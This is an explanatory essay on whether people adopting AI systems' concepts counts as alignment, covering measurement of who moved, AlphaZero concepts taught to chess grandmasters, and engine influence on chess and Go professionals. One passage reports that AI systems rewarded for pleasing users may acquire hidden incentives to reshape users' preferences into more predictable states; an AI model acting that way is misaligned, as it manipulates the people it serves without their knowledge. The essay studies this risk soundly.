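# How people adopt the concepts of AI systems, and whether that counts as alignment

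## What it means for people to move toward a machine's concepts

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act on people's aims and values. Much of this work aims for agreement between people and systems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as arguably the most common approach. In this method, people judge a system's outputs, a model learns to predict those judgements, and training tries to minimize the difference between the people's judgements and the model's. A small difference looks like success, but the same difference could result whether the system learned how people judge or people came to judge as the system does.

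Agreement between people and a machine can grow because either side's concepts changed. Alignment usually aims for machine-side convergence, where the machine's concepts change, rather than human-side convergence, where the people's concepts change.

A measure of how closely people and AI systems agree does not show which side moved toward the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people together with language models (AI systems that produce text) in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, randomly drawn pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. A group with 3 AI members and a group with 18 reached nearly the same level of consensus, about 0.75 and 0.725 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.695 for people alone. In the group with 18, the people moved toward the AI's way of describing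 things significantly more than the AI moved toward theirs. In the group with 3, the AI seems to have moved more, though three AI members are too few to be sure.

Researchers disagree about whether people moving toward a machine's concepts is a problem. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 400 papers and proposed treating "aligning humans to AI" as half of the subject, which includes helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. *Co-Alignment* (2025) goes further and counts mutual adaptation as success. Its method solved 85.5% of navigation tasks, against 70.3% when only the machine adapted, but the people in those tests were simulated. By contrast, *The message hidden within the pattern* (2026) warns of a "reverse alignment problem", in which people simplify their values until machines can satisfy them easily. These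 positions are compatible, since people can adopt both good and bad things from a machine, but researchers still have to tell which has happened.

### Concepts, and the H and M picture

A concept is a way of grouping or judging things that a person or machine can apply to new cases. For example, a person has a machine's concept of rudeness, or something close to it, if they can predict which new messages it will flag as rude, rather than only remember the ones it has already flagged.

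*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept more strictly, as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains no irrelevant information. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks on birds. The researchers also test a concept by checking whether passing it to another person or machine helps the recipient solve a task.

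People can use the same word for different concepts, and so can a person and an AI system. *Alignment Games* (2026) gives the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". One reader takes this to mean bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, while an AI system may act on another interpretation without stating it. Concepts also change while the words for them stay the same. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points to Pluto, which stopped being classified as a planet, and to the morning star and evening star, which turned out to be one object.

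Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and several colleagues use a picture of two overlapping circles. H is what humans represent, including their concepts, their knowledge and the abilities that come with them, and M is the same for the machine. The overlap (M∩H) holds what both have, H−M holds what only humans have, and M−H holds what only the machine has. The standard example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a top professional. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suppose that the move followed some general pattern that nobody has yet understood.

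Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. They cite a single unit in a neural network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. OpenAI named it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that the machine's grouping is the human one. An overlap between human and machine concepts also doesn't show how it arose. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a program that learned chess only by playing itself, yet its network came to encode many concepts that human players use. Neither side had moved toward the other, and presumably both had learned similar things from the game.

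The picture shows H and M at a single moment, but it also helps to sort the ways in which people can move. H can grow by taking in a piece of M−H, which Schut and colleagues attempted by teaching chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero. People can also redraw the boundary of a concept already in the overlap to match the machine's. Or H−M can shrink because people stop using distinctions that the machine lacks. The overlap then becomes a larger part of H although nobody has learned anything, and *The message hidden within the pattern* raises this change as a concern.

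Hewitt and colleagues don't think the circles will simply merge as AI improves. The gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but it will probably widen again once machines exceed that level, and people will then have to expand what they know. In *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kim had already called for a language that would let people learn from AI, and expected it to "also shape us and future AI".

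### Four depths of adoption

Adoption means picking up something from a machine, and it can be shallow or deep. Suppose a woman's email program suggests replies and sorts her inbox.

| What she adopts | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A word | She writes "Sounds great!" because the program keeps offering it | Counts of the phrase before and after |
| A behaviour | She answers most messages at once, in one line | Her habits, with the program on and off |
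| A category | The program files charity appeals with shop adverts; she now treats a charity's paper letter as an advert | How she sorts new items without the program |
| A standard of judgement | She used to enjoy long letters from friends; now she finds them badly written and prefers short, cheerful ones | Her ratings of messages on which the old and new standards disagree |

Evidence for one row is weak evidence for the row below it, and words spread easily. Chen and colleagues traced the words and clusters of meaning in the final descriptions back to whoever had spread them early on. In groups where a third of the members were AI, the AI contributed 60.7% of the final words, but its contribution to the underlying ideas was only about three fifths as large. When half the members were AI, it influenced the ideas more than the words. A related experiment, *LLMs and people both learn to form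 conventions* (2026), found that pairs of one person and one AI increasingly reused earlier wording for the same object, as all pairs did. They were still less accurate than pairs of two AIs, so reusing wording had not given them an equally good understanding of what it referred to.

Behaviour can also mislead. The woman may send one-line replies only because tapping is less work than typing, and go back to paragraphs as soon as the program is gone. People can even converge on something they like less. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants in the group with the most AI members used their group's final description, even though their questionnaires showed less agreement with it than participants in the group with the fewest AI members had with theirs.

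Categories and standards come apart too. A person can file charity appeals under advertising and still think that they deserve an answer.

### Measuring who moved

Suppose that messages have a rudeness score from 0 to 100. A person calls a message rude if it scores 40 or higher, and a machine does so if it scores 70 or higher. Some months later, both use a threshold of 60. The person moved 20 points and the machine moved 10, which closed the 30-point gap, so the person's share of the closed gap is two thirds. The person no longer calls a message with a score of 50 rude, and the machine now calls a message with a score of 65 rude.

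Write h₀ and h₁ for the person's cut-off before and after, and m₀ and m₁ for the machine's, with the machine starting higher. Then:

people's share = (h₁ − h₀) / [(h₁ − h₀) + (m₀ − m₁)]

The calculation needs both sides' starting points. Chen and colleagues use a similar method for descriptions instead of cut-offs. They turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average each side's first-round descriptions, and measure how much closer each participant ended up to the other side's first-round average. Measuring against the other side's latest position would mix the two sides' movements. Using the starting points matters most where people's ratings train a system whose outputs then influence the next ratings, because both sides may move in every round.

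Research on advice uses a closely related measure, the weight on advice, which is the fraction of the distance to a recommendation that a person covers. In the rudeness example it is also two thirds, but only because the gap closed completely. If the person had moved from 40 to 50 and the machine had stayed at 70, the weight on advice would be one third, while the people's share of the closed gap would be 100%. People normally move only part of the way. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, people kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first guess when two AI sources advised them (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*).

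The share can exceed 100%. If the machine moves from 70 to 80 and the person moves from 40 to 80, the person has moved 40 points, although the original gap was only 30. The share also assumes that all movement happens along one line. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, 77 of 400 investors ignored the recommendation. The other 323 typically made part of the recommended change and also shifted money in directions unrelated to it, which a single scale would miss.

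A more serious difficulty is that people's cut-offs also drift without any machine. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some of the students. By the last 200, those students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while students who saw a steady mix had not changed. Telling people to be consistent, and paying them for it, did not remove the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, the concept narrowed. So a person who takes a job answering complaints, and reads far more rude messages than before, might well move their cut-off from 40 to 45 without any AI. If a comparison group without the machine drifts by 5 points, only 15 points of the person's 20-point shift can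 be attributed to the machine.

### Whether the move was an improvement

Nothing so far shows whether 60 is a better cut-off than 40. An outside check can show this, meaning a result that neither the person nor the machine decides, such as who won the game or whether the patient survived. For rudeness, the closest thing to an outside check is whether recipients took offence, but that is weaker evidence if they have been using the same machine.

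Agreement among many people doesn't show that they have understood an AI system correctly. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered 50 questions about how an AI system's written reasoning had worked. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, which is far more agreement than chance would give. The popular answer to those questions was right only 40% of the time.

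People who receive the results of an outside check may still settle on the wrong standard, even though the check shows an observer which one works better. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people look for rare things, such as tumours on a scan. People in sorting tasks tend to widen the rare category when they get no feedback on their accuracy, as Levari's students did. With feedback, they tend to narrow it and miss more of what they are looking for, apparently because a long run of correct "nothing there" answers teaches them to expect nothing.

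The other aid is the original standard, a record of the judgements people made before exposure to the machine, which can be compared with their later judgements. In the rudeness example, it is the 40. Without it, a survey that finds people content with the machine's verdicts proves little. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that even if a system satisfies the preferences people express, this does not show whether it respects those people or has shaped what they want.

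People's original standard has to be recorded before it changes, because they can't be relied on to remember it accurately afterwards. Medical researchers call this problem response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a patient who rates back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The back is no better, but the patient's idea of a 10 has changed. Asking such patients to recall their earlier state is risky, since people who expect to have improved tend to remember the past as worse than it was. Vanier and colleagues also distinguish a change in the scale from a change in which considerations matter most and a change in what the concept being rated means. A useful record of the original standard would therefore include reasons and worked examples as well as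 a cut-off.

The original standard is a baseline and has no special claim to be right. A man who learns that a joke he used to make is insulting will judge it differently afterwards, and his new standard would seem wrong by his old one. Levari and colleagues point out that what counts as a ripe banana may reasonably depend on the other bananas in the shop, but what counts as a tumour should not depend on the other scans seen that day. If there is an outside check, it can override the original standard. Otherwise, the question is whether people changed their minds for reasons they could examine, which leads to disputes over what counts as manipulation.

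### What may be different about AI

Human-side convergence is not new, since people have always taken concepts from teachers and instruments. Someone who owns a thermometer, for example, stops judging a fever by the feel of a forehead. Kanwal and Tran trace the general idea from Aristotle, who thought that moral education should train desire itself, to modern studies of how tools direct attention to some features of the world and away from others.

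The scale of this influence may be new. A teacher reaches a few thousand pupils over a career, and the next school has a different teacher. A few language models reach very many people, and the models resemble one another. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models' judgements with readers' and finds that the models agree with each other but not with readers. Because teachers vary, people can notice when one of them is odd, which is harder to do with models that are similar.

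The reasons behind a machine's concept are also often opaque. When a pupil asks why, a good teacher can usually give an answer that is at least partly true. AlphaGo's move 37 came with no explanation, and the 40% result above suggests that people can misread an AI's reasoning even when it is written out.

Unlike a thermometer, an AI system can be trained in a way that rewards it for changing its users' concepts. If training rewards a system for predicting or pleasing its users, the system can score higher either by adapting to them or by making them easier to predict or please. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that personal assistants may acquire hidden incentives to push users' preferences into more predictable states. Advertisers and flatterers have long had similar incentives, but an AI system could act on them in private, across millions of conversations, without anyone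 having intended it.

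## Chess grandmasters taught concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind trained its chess program AlphaZero only to win games, so its training did not reward it for changing how people think. The rules of chess determine who wins, regardless of how the players or the program evaluated a move. This makes it easier than usual to study whether people learned a concept from a machine and whether it helped them.

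Graepel, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) built AlphaZero by generalising AlphaGo Zero, a program that had reached superhuman strength at Go by playing itself. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A tree search uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue, and AlphaZero plays the move that does best in the search. The network learns from the finished games.

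Chess engines before AlphaZero calculated enormous numbers of moves and judged positions by rules that chess masters had helped programmers write. Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, overtook the best engine of this older kind in 2019 while calculating about a thousand times fewer moves per minute, according to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a study of how engines changed professional chess.

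AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it might have developed concepts that no human has. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* first looked for human concepts by probing, which means trying to predict a concept that people have already defined from the network's internal numbers. Many concepts became predictable at about the stage of training when AlphaZero's opening play was developing fastest. But probing finds only concepts that people can already define, and the researchers ended by asking whether they could learn something new from the network.

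The later layers of a network may be the best place to look for concepts that humans don't already have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level network other than AlphaZero. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

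### Finding a concept in the network

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues set out to find concepts that only AlphaZero had and teach them to people. They published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer turns the board into a long list of numbers called activations (16,384 of them in one layer the researchers used). The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in that position.

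They find the weights by comparing plans. From any position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, positions along the chosen line should score at least as high on it as positions along a rejected line. The researchers look for the smallest set of weights that meets this condition:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

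Here v is the list of weights, zₜ⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the same for the rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. The term ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. Minimising it pushes most of the weights to zero, which is how the method leaves out irrelevant information. Suppose that there were only two activations, which were 5 and 2 in the chosen line and 1 and 2 in the rejected one. Only the first activation distinguishes the lines, so the second would get a weight of zero. (Read literally, the formula also allows every weight to be zero, so a working version needs something to exclude that answer, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.)

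Many sets of weights could separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers added further rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by preventing something, and ignored pairs whose two lines AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions where it disagreed with an earlier version of itself. The earlier version was 75 points weaker on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so the later one would be expected to score about 61% against it. The researchers also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They counted how many independent directions AlphaZero's activations spanned for each set, as a rough proxy for the number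 of concepts. In the layer with 16,384 of them, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rook are positioned to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to White's first row and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but in AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

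### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the candidates described something people already knew, or fitted only one position. The researchers removed these with two filters.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the same weights again favour AlphaZero's chosen line. They needed a student that did not yet have the concept, so they used an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

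The student improved much more when it learned from prototypes, even on test positions unrelated to the concept. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training to reach. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, because the researchers required a student that rarely agreed with the final version.

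The novelty filter asks whether a concept is easier to build out of AlphaZero's games than out of human ones. The researchers extracted the main patterns in the activations from each set of games, and tried to reconstruct the concept's weights by combining those patterns:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero patterns

They kept a concept only if this number stayed positive no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

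The novelty score depends on moves that people played. If grandmasters often consider an idea but reject it, the idea will be rare in their games, and the filter may count it as new.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

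Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had to work out any common idea from the examples. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player seems to count the first set twice, because the teaching stage reused it. The scores come from 12 to 16 puzzles before the teaching and about as many after it.

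| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 version. The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. The 2025 version also reports that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles better than 15, so one of the published numbers is probably an error. Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after.

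One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were asked to see. White has a bishop to bring into play on move nine. The grandmaster moved it to e3 (9.Be3), a natural move that develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal, in Black's half of the board. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

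A few moves later, Black moves a knight, exposing White's queen to capture. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, ultimately giving up the queen, conventionally valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

In the other published puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the idea the puzzles share as improving the placement of pieces while using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, though they concede that it is hard to state. The grandmaster who studied the concept called the plan in this second puzzle "not natural", and solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four new ones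 afterwards.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The preprint discusses one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. The solutions to the puzzles for that concept were the pawn moves 33.g4 and 18.a4. Schut and colleagues suggest that some concepts may be harder to teach, that puzzles differ in difficulty and that players may overthink. Each stage had only four puzzles per concept, so one unusually hard position could turn a gain into a loss.

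### Did they learn the concepts?

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses producing a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

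The missing control group is a bigger problem. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions knows to look for strange moves, and might do better on the next dozen puzzles without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas routinely, so such a hint should help them less than it would help weaker players. That is plausible, but they could have tested it. They had trained their student network on random AlphaZero positions as well as on prototypes, and could have run the same comparison with people. If grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves had improved just as much, the gain would have come from a general hint to look for odd moves.

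The scoring is also a problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study therefore directly measures human convergence toward the machine, and it found that the grandmasters' choices did move closer to AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move is usually good, but a position can have several good moves, and a player who found a different one would have scored nothing.

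*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether grandmasters had anything new to learn. On this view, they often know an idea and notice it in the position, but reject it because they miss one critical move later. Schut and colleagues agree that luring a pawn forward to create a weakness is an old idea. 9.Bg5 is strong because of a queen sacrifice several moves later, which works or fails depending on the pawn's square. AlphaZero can check this by search far more reliably than a person can, so the grandmaster may have lacked only the calculation.

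This objection explains the low scores before the teaching better than it explains the improvement. Looking through a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions is unlikely to make a world champion much better at calculating, but it could change which moves seem worth calculating. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that people learn from experience which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero connects ideas and positions differently and gives less weight to the value of the pieces. If so, the grandmasters may have kept their old ideas and begun considering them in more kinds of position. That would still change their concepts, though less than learning an idea no human had ever had. Such a change is also hard to distinguish from the effect of the general hint to look for strange moves, which is why the missing comparison matters so much.

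### AlphaZero's ideas in tournament play

A game between two people tests a concept in a way the puzzles could not, because neither the player nor AlphaZero judges whether the idea worked, and the opponent tries to make it fail. If players who adopt a machine's concept win more often against players who have not, they have gained something besides agreement with the machine.

*Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (Piezunka, 2023) used this test to study the first generation of chess computers. It analysed 1.6 million tournament games played between 1970 and 2000 by more than 50,000 players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union and its successor states. Chess computers did not become available to everyone at once, so the study could compare players who had gained access with players who had not. According to the published version, *Training With AI*, the computers helped people improve,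 mainly by substituting for scarce human training partners. But people who trained with them did not learn to exploit the mistakes that human opponents make.

Much of the evidence about AlphaZero comes from players' own accounts. DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In January 2019, grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published the book *Game Changer*. It drew on more than two thousand unpublished games, according to the article *Game Changer (AlphaZero)* in The Week in Chess. They presented the book at a tournament in the Netherlands attended by many of the world's best players.

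One chapter covers AlphaZero's habit of advancing the h-pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board on the side where kings usually shelter. Traditional advice was to fight for the centre first and to treat early edge-pawn moves as slow and possibly weakening. AlphaZero often pushes this pawn all the way up to the enemy king, where it takes away squares the king could use and can leave it cramped for the rest of the game.

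*When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) describes how AlphaZero's idea of advancing the h-pawn reached top players. Peter Heine Nielsen led the analytical team of Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. In the spring of 2019, Shakhriyar Mamedyarov had a chance to push his h-pawn deep into Carlsen's position. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have done so, but Mamedyarov followed the traditional plan, and neither the commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned the alternative. Two months later, Carlsen ran his own h-pawn up the board against Mamedyarov and trapped a black bishop in the corner. That month he said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited both AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

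Carlsen seems to have adopted a general idea from AlphaZero as well as a specific move. Sadler and Regan had noticed that AlphaZero tends to keep free squares around its king, even early in the game. Against Levon Aronian later that year, Carlsen moved his king to the more exposed side of the board, in a position where White had always chosen the sheltered side. His king had four free squares there, while Aronian's had two. If AlphaZero's games inspired the choice, as Nielsen suggests, Carlsen was applying its concept to a new case.

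The results of these games are less impressive than the ideas. Carlsen beat Alexander Grischuk in another game in which he advanced the h-pawn, but Mamedyarov managed to draw a position that Nielsen considers strategically lost, and Aronian also drew. Nielsen does not claim that Carlsen's king move is better than the traditional one. He also chose these games to illustrate a story, so they cannot show how much more often elite players began to advance the h-pawn, or whether doing so won them more points.

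Some broader evidence suggests that AlphaZero changed how people play. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites *AlphaZero Ideas*, by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022), as evidence that the program influenced professional players' style. Anicker reports that grandmasters started advancing their edge pawns almost immediately, and that the practice is now common in elite chess. A change in style does not show that players improved, and they may have learned a distorted version of AlphaZero's approach. Nielsen points out that its reputation for reckless attack comes largely from the first ten published games. As Black, AlphaZero also favoured the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess.

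### Copying moves and judging them

Anicker followed chess forums and interviews and analysed 271 hours of commentary on world championships and their qualifying tournaments from 2013 to 2024. He found that players often memorise more from engines than they understand. They learn long sequences of opening moves, then go wrong soon after an opponent deviates from them. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between a player's computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible". In such cases the player has adopted the engine's moves without the concepts behind them.

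Players also judge chess by a different standard now. Chess websites and commentators rate a game by its "accuracy", or how closely its moves match an engine's preferred ones, and they often define a mistake as a drop in the engine's evaluation. Keymer, a top-20 player, said in 2023 that people can no longer correct engines. Commentators still praise moves that the engine dislikes, but they tend to call them good "practically speaking", a phrase that appears 24 times in Anicker's transcripts.

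An accuracy score measures only how closely a player's moves match the engine's, so it cannot show whether moving toward the engine helped. Some grandmasters deliberately choose slightly worse moves early in the game so that their opponents cannot rely on memorised lines. Anicker thinks this explains why Bilalić and colleagues found elite players becoming less precise in recent years. These players may be scoring more points against people even as their accuracy falls.

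### What results between people can miss

Results have a blind spot of their own, which comes from the way chess ratings work. The Elo system predicts a player's score from the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. A concept that helps every player equally therefore doesn't change their ratings. If two equally rated players both become much stronger, each is still expected to score ½ against the other, and neither rating moves.

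This may have happened after September 2020, when the free engine Stockfish added a neural network to its evaluation and gave players everywhere access to much stronger analysis. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. Ratings hardly changed, but the share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28%. Stronger players draw more often, so people were now getting results previously typical of higher-rated players. By this measure, a player rated 2000 after the change resembled one rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 resembled one rated 1906.

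The increase in draws was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours, so it did not come from a change in who was playing. The cause is harder to identify because the pandemic interrupted tournament chess for about a year and a half during the same period. Ben-Moshe and Genesove also had no data on moves, openings or engine use. Players may have drawn more often because they understood chess better, or partly because more of them had memorised the same safe lines.

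When chess players all improve together, draws can show it even though ratings don't. As Ben-Moshe and Genesove observe, Go games almost never end in a draw, so researchers looking for a general improvement among Go players have had to judge the quality of their moves, using an engine as the benchmark.

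## Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. Games normally can't end in a draw, so draw rates can't show whether players in general have improved. Researchers have instead used Go engines to grade professionals' moves. The grades rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, but it is disputed whether professionals came to understand the game better or mostly memorised what engines play.

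### Grading 71 years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They graded each move with KataGo, a free engine that plays far better than any person. KataGo chose its own preferred move in the same position, then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score for the professional's move is:

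decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

Suppose KataGo estimates that Black has a 54% chance of winning after KataGo's top move and a 51% chance after the move Black played. Black's move is 3 percentage points worse, so it scores 97. A move that matches KataGo's top move scores 100.

Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose by about 0.6 percentage points per move. The study examined only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. An improvement of 0.6 points on each of those 30 moves would save a player about 18 points in total.

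The researchers also measured novelty, by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their database contained:

novelty = 60 − the number of that move

A game that leaves known sequences at move 10 has a novelty score of 50, and one that leaves them at move 25 scores 35. Novelty tends to fall over time because every new game adds to the known sequences. After 2016 it rose, which means players were leaving known sequences earlier.

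Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty partly explains the better play. Before 2016, the move that took a game out of known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after the researchers adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09 points. These new moves therefore improved by about 1.1 points, against 0.6 for the rest. But a game has at most one such move among the 60, so their extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average gain. Leaving known sequences early may also have led to better moves later, which this comparison would miss.

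A larger problem is that these grades, like accuracy scores in chess, reward playing like an engine. KataGo's estimates deserve some trust because it plays better than anyone, but players can raise their scores without understanding why its moves work. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used a related measure to study professionals' learning, then showed that it could also identify a professional who had cheated with an engine during a match. Learning from an engine and secretly consulting one both bring a player's moves closer to the engine's, so the grades reveal little about what the player was thinking.

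### Seeing how an engine evaluates a move

Shin, Kim and Kim asked what players needed to see to learn. They measured the win rate a player loses by not choosing the engine's move, which is the bracketed part of the decision quality formula. Using the engine Leela Zero, they calculated this loss for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points per move, and the median was 1.7.

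After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, the average loss barely fell. It fell much further after October 2017, when Leela Zero and other open-source engines became available. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. With an open-source engine, a player can enter any position, compare the estimated win rates of different moves and see how the engine predicts the game will continue. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from seeing the engine's reasoning, not just its moves.

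"Reasoning" here means percentages and likely continuations. The engine doesn't explain its choices in words, so players still have to work out the general idea themselves, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess puzzles. The open-source engines also gave players far more practice, because a professional could check every position from their own games each evening, which nobody could do with AlphaGo. Players had only 19 months to learn from AlphaGo before the new engines arrived, so some of the later improvement may have been a delayed response to AlphaGo's games.

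In a 2025 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Choi, Kim and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves by professionals and found a similar improvement. Players made fewer errors after strong engines became available, and their worst errors were less serious. The gains were largest early in the game, and younger players gained more than older ones. But an earlier working paper from the same project covered 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, exactly 30 per game. A full game runs to around 240 moves, so this research can't show much about how professionals play the rest of the game.

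### Memorised corners

The most detailed objection to these findings comes from Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player, writing as tuesdaybornwhale in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* Vazquez Nuñez thinks the data show players copying engines in the opening and gaining almost nothing in the rest of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim had found that the improvement came mostly in the first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues then limited the larger study to the first 60 moves because learning from AI seemed to be concentrated there.

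According to Vazquez Nuñez, the first 60 moves seldom decide a game between strong players. Much of the opening consists of joseki, standard sequences that players memorize, usually played in a corner of the board. In a typical tournament game, she makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60. She thinks professionals have replaced their old joseki with the ones engines prefer, but don't understand them well enough to play better once the sequences end.

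Shin and colleagues had tested in several ways whether memorisation explained the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, though players could hardly have memorised the right move, because by move 21, 99% of games had entered a sequence that no earlier game contained. Players' replies immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves had improved as well.

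Novelty still rose when the researchers counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose when they added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying new sequences from engines, this addition should have made many of their apparently new moves count as old.

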